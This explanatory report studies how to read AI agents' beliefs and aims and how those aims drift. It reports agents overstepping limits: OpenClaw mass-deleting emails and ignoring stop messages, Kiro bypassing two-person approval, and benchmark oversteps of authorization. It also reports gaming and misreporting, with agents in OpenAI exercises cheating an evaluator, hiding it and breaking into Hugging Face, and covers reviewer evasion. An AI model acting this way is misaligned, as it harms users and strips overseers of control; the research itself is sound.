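An obvious remedy is to train the agent to answer questions about what it believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where latent knowledge means information that a model uses internally but does not report. They imagined adding a reporter, a component that receives the model's internal state and a question and returns an answer. Training might produce a reporter that translates what the internal state represents into an answer, but it might instead produce one that works out what a human observer would believe and reports that.

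Suppose trainers want a hotel-booking agent to answer the question "Is the room reserved?" They collect 1,000 bookings and label each by looking at the final screen. In 20 of them, the screen shows a confirmation, but the agent has also read a message from the payment system that the card failed.

| Bookings | Final screen | What the agent's state represents | Trainers' label | Translating reporter | Human-simulating reporter |
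|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Confirmed | Reserved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80 | Error | Not reserved | No | No | No |
| 20 | Confirmed | Not reserved | Yes | No | Yes |

The translating reporter disagrees with the labels in 20 cases, or 2%, and the simulating reporter in none, so training on these labels would favour the simulating reporter, which repeats the trainers' mistakes. If the trainers notice that some screens are unreliable and discard the 20 doubtful bookings, both reporters score perfectly on the remaining 980, and the data give no reason to prefer either one. Training will then produce whichever reporter is easier to find, and the two will differ only after deployment, when a card payment fails but the screen still shows a confirmation page.

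The trainers could call the hotel and correct the 20 labels. The original simulating reporter would then have a 2% error rate and the translator none. But a simulating reporter that predicts what a person would believe after reading the screen and calling the hotel would also score perfectly. It would go wrong only when the clerk was also mistaken and the agent knew it. Better checking reduces the cases in which a simulating reporter and the translator differ, but never eliminates them.

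For a hotel room, it may be enough to go by what a person who had called the hotel would believe, because most travellers would gladly accept that. The problem gets harder the more an agent knows that nobody can reasonably check.

One proposed solution is to reward simplicity, on the grounds that reporting a fact takes less computation than modelling a person who thinks about it. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would always hold. An agent's internal concepts may be so unlike ours that translating them is complicated, while a model trained on human text is already good at predicting what people say.

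Another idea is to do without human labels and rely on logic. If a model's state represents a statement as true, it should represent the negation as false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched the activations for a quantity p that behaves like a probability of truth, by minimising

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

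where x⁺ is a question answered "yes" and x⁻ the same question answered "no". The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the lazy solution of setting both to a half.

The method can fail because many things other than knowledge are consistent in this sense. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula equally well. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the prompt, the method often recovered that opinion instead of the right answer. A simulated human observer also has consistent opinions, so the formula cannot distinguish between the two reporters.

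### What the agent saw and heard

With a text-only agent, a user can at least read the input the agent received. If an agent that works from a screenshot writes "the direct flight is sold out", the user needs to know whether the page marked the flight as sold out and whether that was why the agent skipped it.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested whether models acknowledge misleading cues planted in the text of some questions and the images of others. Models, including those built for reasoning, rarely mentioned subtle cues in images compared with explicit cues in text. Many models also reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another. A monitor can use that pattern as a warning, but only if it sees the full chain of thought.

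*MIRAGE* (2026) tested models on questions about images but left the images out. Leading models still described the missing pictures in detail and reasoned from them, in some cases reporting signs of disease in medical scans that nobody had supplied. They also scored well on benchmarks that were supposed to require images, though their scores fell markedly when they were told to guess without a picture. A description of a missing picture cannot be the evidence behind a model's answer, however specific it sounds. A user could check an agent in a similar way by withholding a screenshot and seeing whether the agent notices.

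Results for sound are more encouraging but limited. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reworded the models' chains of thought, cut them short, replaced parts with filler and inserted mistakes. The answers generally changed as they should if the models were relying on the text. But because the tests changed only the text, they could show a link between the chain and the answer, not that the chain described the recording correctly. An agent on the phone to a hotel could mishear "eleven" as "seven", reason faithfully from seven, and cancel a suitable room.

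Some models now reason partly in images. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could crop, rotate and enlarge an image as part of its chain of thought. A crop shows a supervisor where the model looked, but not what it concluded. Google, at most settings, returns the intermediate images that its image-generating models produce as they work. It also warns developers in its guide to Gemini's reasoning that image thoughts may come without a text summary.

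*Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) trained a model to insert its own hidden vectors into the sequence as visual thoughts. The model could use them to solve spatial puzzles, but it never drew a picture that a person could look at.

Sheffield and colleagues count images as readable steps if the model learned to produce them by imitating ordinary images, but they call reasoning in several media "somewhat more fraught" than reasoning in text. One difficulty is that pixels, unlike words, can vary by tiny amounts. If training sends corrections back through an image to make it more useful to the next stage of the model, the image can end up carrying information that no viewer would notice. Sheffield and colleagues don't count images trained this way as readable steps.

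### Whether there are beliefs and intentions to read

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent has beliefs or intentions at all, and their answers lead to different ways of looking for them.

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs reliably predicts what it does, whatever is inside it. On this view, a user can test whether the booking agent believed the direct flight was full by changing the page and watching what the agent does, as researchers did with the relocated coin. If the agent books the direct flight as soon as the label reads "2 seats left", it had believed the flight was full. If two accounts of its beliefs predict its behaviour equally well in every circumstance, there is no hidden fact about which one is correct. In practice, however, a user sees an agent in only a few circumstances,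 and the important ones may come later.

Others hold that a belief is an internal representation with a particular role, so two systems could behave alike and believe different things. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four requirements for such a representation. It should be accurate reasonably often, and it should be coherent, so that the model does not represent a claim and its negation as both true. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. This report's functional definition of belief is close to this view, especially in its emphasis on use. On this view, reading an agent's beliefs means examining its activations, but a representation that a researcher can detect may still not be a belief, because the agent may ignore it.

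Another view is that an agent's beliefs belong to a character the model is playing. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compared a chatbot to an actor who improvises a part. When the chatbot gives a false answer, the character may be mistaken or lying, but the model itself need not believe the answer or intend to deceive. If so, a question about the agent's beliefs gets the character's reply, and new instructions can change the character. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment is an example, since the opinion they recovered belonged to a person who existed only in the prompt. A user would then need to know which part the model is playing and what might cause it to switch. The part can still have real effects, because an agent playing a careless assistant spends real money.

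The most sceptical view is that an agent has no beliefs or aims to read. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Someone who accepts this should check an agent's statements about its beliefs against the world, as with any other output, and not try to find out whether they are sincere. Bender and Koller limited their claim to training on form alone, so it applies less clearly to multimodal agents, which connect words to screens, sounds and the results of their own actions.

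Intentions raise a slightly different problem, because a user may be able to read an agent's plan without learning how firmly the agent is committed to it. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), described an intention as a commitment that resists reconsideration and constrains later plans. Someone who intends to take the Thursday flight looks for hotels from Thursday and stops comparing Friday flights. An AI agent that writes "take the Thursday flight" in its plan and then chooses the hotel to fit has something that functions this way, and a user with access to the plan could read part of that commitment. But if the agent would drop the plan as soon as a cheaper Friday fare appeared, the plan makes it look more committed than it is, and the user could find this out only by testing it with such a fare.

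## Do an agent's beliefs and aims change while it works?

An agent can finish a task with different beliefs and aims than it started with, even though the model's parameters stay fixed. Its next action depends on both those parameters and its context, the prompt that the harness extends at every step. The context may also include notes from past sessions or another agent's history.

A model's context window limits how much it can take in at once. When a long task approaches the limit, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent carries on without it. Researchers distinguish this from goal drift, in which the agent gradually departs from the user's aim during a long task.

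### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent she ran on a Mac mini, had deleted her email without permission. Goldman (2026) reported the case for *Fortune* in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox.

In Yue's own account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It began to trash emails in bulk. Yue messaged it to ask what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer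 and killed the agent's processes.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. When Yue then asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It apologised and wrote a rule into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting.

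The admission is weak evidence of what the agent had in its context when it deleted the emails. Yue's question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same answer even if compaction had removed the original. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished a run, or the model may have received them and carried on.

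Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports that Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. The compaction summary would show whether her own instruction had survived, but none of these accounts reproduces it.

### What compaction removes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the case with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They told it to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any, let the history grow to 100,000 tokens, compacted it into a summary, and then sent a neutral message such as "continue". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent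 deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found the same pattern with seven models and rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes. To check that the cause was the missing rule and not the length of the history, Chen edited the summaries by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted the rule and never when Chen put it back.

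The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though each figure rests on only 15 episodes. Compaction had much less effect on rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing secrets. The rules most at risk were those specific to one organisation, which the agent knew only from its context.

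*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of repeated compaction. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program and were told not to copy it, use the internet or wrap the original. The first summary omitted about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule that dropped out rarely came back.

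They also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what to build from the files it has already written, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may appear only in the conversation.

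Wang and colleagues report a far lower average under harsher conditions, with summaries keeping only 17% of instructions. They mostly used smaller open models and placed a single instruction at the start of a very long history, often assembled from separate conversations. With histories of 10,000 tokens, some summaries kept about 90%. The loss therefore varies a great deal with the model and the session.

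Compaction doesn't explain every change in an agent. Salle and colleagues found that the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far 23 models departed from their usual assistant persona in long coding sessions. Many departed substantially, but the 169 compactions in those sessions had almost no effect on this.

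### Lost instruction, new facts or goal drift

Suppose a user tells an agent to keep the flight to Lisbon under 400 euros, and several hours later it buys one for 450. The purchase alone does not show why the agent exceeded the limit. Someone with access to the harness can read the exact context the model received before it paid, then rerun the decision with parts of that context changed.

| Explanation | What the context contains | What happens in a rerun |
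|---|---|---|
| Lost instruction | No mention of the 400-euro limit | The agent stays under 400 once the limit is back |
| Update on new facts | The limit, and an email moving the workshop a day earlier | The agent stays under 400 if the email is removed; a fresh agent with the limit and the email also pays 450 |
| Goal drift | The limit, and nothing that would justify breaking it | A fresh agent with the same instructions and facts, but without the long history, stays under 400 |

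Each rerun needs repeating, because a model can choose differently from the same context. If a fresh agent makes the same choice, that shows only that the new email accounts for the purchase. Whether the update was reasonable depends on what the user would have wanted, and many users would have preferred to be asked first.

The explanations can also overlap. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the summary omitted the instruction to wait and described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam. When they restated the instruction straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13. A bad summary can thus give the agent a different aim, which may persist after the missing instruction is restated.

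Agents also make mistakes when the user changes the instructions openly. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents in conversations where users replaced or withdrew requests. The agents did worse than in conversations with the same number of turns but no such changes, so length was not the main problem. They often dropped a withdrawn request correctly but made mistakes elsewhere. A common error was putting a new value in the wrong field. For example, an agent might change the outbound flight when the user asked to change the return flight.

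### Experiments on goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes the first detailed experiments on this question. Language models acted as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm, each with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. They then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score measured how far this pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks suited to its original goal. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

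The four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 rounds of trading when the profit goal was stated plainly. They scored between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. Telling them that this was their only goal removed nearly all the drift.

A harder version tested whether a subgoal could displace the goal. The agent had to pursue profit first so that it could cut emissions later, and then notice when to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell the stocks they had bought for the subgoal more often than they bought new stocks of the wrong kind.

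To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main reason. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random sentences, agents became more likely to go wrong as the examples accumulated. This suggests that an agent tends to continue the pattern of its earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

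Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. They measured drift at each round as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T,

where S is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means the agent has gone over to the other goal entirely. Under pressure for 30 rounds, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models stayed at or near zero, while GPT-4o mini again drifted.

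The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them GPT-4o mini's history after 30 rounds and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. This matters when a company starts a job with a cheap model and passes it to a better one once the work gets difficult, because the better model receives the instructions along with many examples of them not being followed.

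Most agents recovered from the same kind of hand-off in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put a queue of patients in order, possibly because the task was simpler. Unclear instructions also accounted for some of the apparent drift in the trading test. GPT-5-mini did not recover fully until it was told that it had to use the whole budget, including the money in stocks it already held.

Newer models drift less on these tests, but Arike and colleagues had warned that their test was too easy to be useful for comparing future models. It offers two clearly opposed goals and lasts tens of rounds, whereas an agent today may work for hours on a job with many competing requirements. The models in the 2026 test are now about a year old. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task message as a new goal and lost the original request. It says GPT-6 Astra does this less, but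 gives no figure. Newer models also seem to write better summaries. In the rebuilding task, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

### How reading and conversation change beliefs

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. They measured both what the models said and what the models did, such as which of several tools a model chose when each choice implied a position.

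| Activity in between | Model | Stated beliefs that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Debate with another model | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Reading political texts | Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Reading political texts | GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Researching a topic online | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The debates were about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety questions, while the reading and research were about political topics. Nobody tried to persuade the models during the reading and research, which are closer to an agent's ordinary work. The changes there were smaller, and some may be ordinary variation between answers. With some texts, the effect grew as the models read more, up to 80,000 tokens.

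After GPT-5 did research, its actions changed more often than its stated beliefs. In conversations designed to persuade, stated beliefs shifted within a few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. A user who asks an agent midway whether its view has changed may therefore get an answer that doesn't match what the agent will do.

These were opinions on contested questions, so the results do not show how often an agent changes its mind about facts, such as whether a flight is full. An agent may also fail to update a factual belief when it should. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions about information that had changed over time. The model got 36 wrong, and two AI judges agreed that in 16 of those it had relied on outdated information. Human reviewers tended to attribute errors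 to this cause less often.

### Memory and authority between sessions

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and retrieve some of them in the next, and either step can change what an agent believes about its user. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can exaggerate a preference. A note that someone prefers aisle seats might become one that says they refuse any other seat.

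A correct note is no help if the agent doesn't retrieve it. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a simulated user wanted food only from merchants rated 4.3 or higher. One memory system failed to retrieve this rule, and the agent ordered from a merchant rated 4.0. On a later order the system failed again, but the agent happened to choose a merchant rated 4.7. That order was correct, so it would have given the user no reason to suspect that the agent was working without the rule. Yue's agent could likewise fail to retrieve the rule it wrote into its memory.

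Permissions can also outlast their purpose. A traveller might let an agent use the company card for a trip to Lisbon, and a month later the agent might find the saved permission and use the card to renew a subscription. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Existing systems can grant and check permissions, but almost none can let them expire or withdraw them when circumstances change. The agent's permissions then grow without anyone deciding to extend them.

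An agent can also inherit authority that someone else was given for another purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a more gradual problem, in which a user approves many plausible steps that together produce something the user never authorised. The agent's aim need not have changed in either case.

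### Notes, pinned rules and searchable histories

The best-supported way to keep an instruction from being lost is to store it outside the summary. Chen's harness stored the rule separately and put it back after every compaction, which reduced violations from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens. Rules in the harness's standing instructions also survived, because compaction left those instructions untouched.

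This works only if somebody has identified the rule in advance. *Lost in Context Compaction* tested automating this by having a small model read each of the user's messages and copy any lasting constraint to a separate list. The list captured 90–95% of the constraints. In a test where a model had to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that didn't, adding the list raised correct choices from about 54% to 93–96%. Such a list would also have to drop rules that the user later withdraws, or the agent would keep following them.

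OpenAI's Astra in Codex can instead keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, so the details don't pass through one summary after another. It can also search its earlier context windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and has not published measurements of how much it helps.

The most closely related independent evidence is not encouraging, though it concerns older models and a simpler design. Salle and colleagues saved each agent's full history to a file before compaction and told the agent where to find it. Task scores did not improve on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not test whether the file helped agents follow their rules.

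A searchable history seems better suited to recovering facts than prohibitions. An agent that needs a test result can tell it is missing and search for it, but an agent that has lost the instruction "don't delete anything yet" may have no reason to search. For an instruction like Yue's, a harness that blocks deletion until the user approves would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on the agent's memory.

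## Do more capable agents keep closer to what the user wants?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents keep closer to what the user wants. In the tests of goal drift, newer models held to their instructions better than older ones. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than the model before it and exceeded its authority far less on OpenAI's own tests. But in a comparison of four current models, those that finished more tasks were not generally better at staying within bounds. In a study of shopping decisions, the larger models in a family often steered rich users most strongly towards expensive options. A more capable agent is better at working out what its user meant, but it is also better at achieving whatever it aims at, which can take it further from what the user wants if their aims differ.

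### Optimising an incomplete measure

An agent works from a proxy, or stand-in, for what its user wants, such as an instruction or the reward its developer used in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that such rewards are often unavoidably wrong in some respect, much as contracts are unavoidably incomplete.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that has limited resources and optimises a proxy covering only some of the features of the world the user cares about. The paper gives the exact conditions under which the user's overall utility falls without limit as the agent keeps raising its proxy score.

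A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a traveller cares about savings, s, and convenience, c, and the available flights trade one against the other, so that s + c = 10. The traveller's satisfaction is

U = ln s + ln c,

which means that each feature matters more the less of it there is. The instruction mentions only price, so the agent's proxy is s alone.

| How hard the agent searches | Savings (the proxy) | Convenience | Traveller's satisfaction |
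|---|---|---|---|
| Takes an early offer | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| Compares the main airlines | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| Adds obscure routes | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| Finds nearly every deal | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Finds the cheapest possible trip | 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The agent's score rises with every row. The traveller benefits at first, because a low price is part of what they want, but then becomes worse and worse off. A mediocre agent that stopped at the second row would serve the traveller best.

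How much the user loses depends on the formula for satisfaction. If it were √s + √c, the cheapest possible trip would still score about 3.19, compared with 4.47 for the best one. Many errands are like this, since a miserable connection spoils only a day. A request to free up disk space is closer to the logarithmic case, because the agent could delete the company's only copy of its customer records, which the instruction doesn't mention.

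Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the user can do better if the proxy can refer to every feature, or if the user can revise the proxy as the agent works. For example, if the agent shows the traveller the offer in the third row before paying, the traveller can revise the proxy in time by replying "nothing before 7 a.m."

A proxy can include the right goal and still fail because of a small error elsewhere. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward M for reaching the real goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything more. The proxy also mistakenly gives a small reward for a step on the way to the goal, and an agent that stays at that step earns M/20 per period on average. If a full round trip to the goal takes 100 periods, pursuing the goal earns only about M/100 per period, so an agent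 that maximises its average score never reaches it. Similarly, a research agent with a large reward for each completed report and a small one for each relevant document might keep collecting documents.

A better understanding of the user counteracts this, and even a rough one can prevent most of the damage. The instruction left out convenience, but a capable model can predict that few people want to leave at 4 a.m. Suppose the agent gives convenience a weight w and maximises ln s + w ln c. It will then choose s = 10/(1 + w). With w = 0.1, the traveller's satisfaction is 2.11. With w = 0.5, it is 3.10, close to the best possible 3.22, even though the agent gives convenience only half the weight that the traveller does.

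But knowing what the traveller wants helps only if the agent gives that knowledge some weight when it chooses. A model could predict the traveller's complaint perfectly and still book the 4 a.m. flight. We can't work out from theory alone how much weight a trained model will give such knowledge, so we have to observe what agents do.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The clearest real case of agents chasing a score occurred during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, described it that September in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and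 of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The grade in a security exercise is meant to measure skill, but an agent that learns how the grading works can raise its grade without showing more skill. The agents' capability determined how far they got. Weaker agents with the same aim would probably have been stopped by the network restrictions, and their developer might never have noticed what they were after.

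In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about have now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel draws an immediate lesson about lapses in basic cybersecurity and safeguards that are not keeping pace with capabilities. It is more worried that the way developers now train agents can give them goals nobody intended, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions.

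The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. It doesn't predict a severe case, or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. But it also doesn't accept that stopping these agents shows that people will keep control of more capable ones.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of model alignment. They argue that this makes a company's misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from corporate liability, a well-tested remedy. They make a good case that OpenAI should answer for the break-in, since it ran the exercises. But better network security would not have changed what the agents were trying to do, and a firm that later deployed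 a similar agent on its own less secure network would have the same problem.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents overstep in everyday work, because it involved large-scale exercises in breaking into computers, and few users ask for anything like that.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, looked at more ordinary jobs. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, defines each task by an authorization contract with three parts,

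A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C is a list of criteria for completing the task, and O is a list of actions that the instruction does not authorise. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C. It is out of authorization if the agent performs at least one action in O. The two judgements are independent, so an agent can pass one and fail the other. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent posts sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task and exceeded its authority.

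Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks, 44 from documented cases in which a real agent had overstepped and 242 that are variations on those cases. The tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. The simulated environment does not block the unauthorised action, but there is always a permitted way to finish the job. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses anything out of scope, but never volunteers a warning.

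Every task is designed to put the agent under some pressure to overstep, drawn from a list of 14 kinds. For example, the instruction may be vague, or an old permission may look as if it still applies. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or somebody without authority may describe the forbidden action as reasonable. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure comes from malicious text that a third party planted.

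Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. An AI judge read each run. A human checked 100 of the runs and agreed with 97 of the judge's verdicts on authorization and all of its verdicts on completion.

| Model | Tasks completed | Out of authorization, low effort | Out of authorization, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
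| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

Overall, the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That reads too much into the figure, because they modelled every task on a known failure. The figure measures how agents behave when tempted to overstep, and the rate for routine errands is probably lower. However, the benchmark counts only the oversteps listed for each task, so it misses any that nobody had anticipated.

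Agents overstepped their scope about as often in the runs they completed (19.1%) as in those they didn't (19.7%), and across the 24 configurations the completion rate and the overstepping rate had zero correlation. In one failed run, the user had asked for this quarter's target figure from a workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps. Given these rates, a user can't take a completed task as evidence that the agent stayed in scope. The results are weaker evidence about how capability relates to overstepping, because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so the test can't distinguish their abilities well.

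Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall: they overstepped at a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less when it reasoned more, while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both changes were statistically significant across all harnesses combined, but not in any single harness. Extra reasoning can help an agent notice a limit, but presumably it can also help the agent find an argument for crossing one.

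Some models overstepped more often in one harness than in another. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 18.9% of runs in Anthropic's Claude SDK and in about 14% in each of the other two harnesses.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under an innocent pressure (23.5% of runs) than under a malicious one (17.6%). One possible reason is that developers train models heavily against planted instructions and less against vague requests or tempting shortcuts. Agents did not overstep at a significantly different rate when the forbidden action would do direct harm. More than a third of oversteps came in tasks where the action would do no direct harm, so a safety test that checks only for damage would miss them.

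Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This fits the idea that a user who can revise the proxy gets a better result. The association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking was the cause, because agents may be more careful in general in the runs where they ask. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked its first question after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. Real users may also help less than the simulated one, who was always available and never approved anything out of scope.

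If someone delegates the same job every week, one run in which the agent stays within its authority is only limited evidence that it will keep doing so. Zhang and colleagues had each configuration run 30 of the tasks three times. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three, and it completed the task within its authority all three times in only 63.6%.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

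OpenAI's results from September 2026 are far better. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and records whether the model goes beyond the authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

A second test covers ordinary computer use, using tasks OpenAI selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of the tasks and Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI published results for several Claude models on the same test, along with their scores on ability tests.

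| Model | Bad outcomes in computer use | Business automation | General intelligence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 41.4% | 61.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | 31.4% | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 26.9% | 63.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | 17.4% | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 18.1% | 60.9 |

The models that were better at business automation generally caused fewer bad outcomes, and this pattern holds within each company's models. That is some evidence that more capable agents keep closer to what the user wants. But the pattern is much weaker on the general index, where Astra ranks below all three Claude models despite causing the fewest bad outcomes. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of ability from the effect of safety training, which improved over the same months.

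Automatic review of an agent's actions closed most of the gap between Sol and Astra. With OpenAI's reviewer switched on, Sol's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. The reviewer can refuse an action. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get round a refusal, even when OpenAI had made evading the reviewer possible and the only way to finish the task. Sol tried to get round a refusal in 0.29% of cases.

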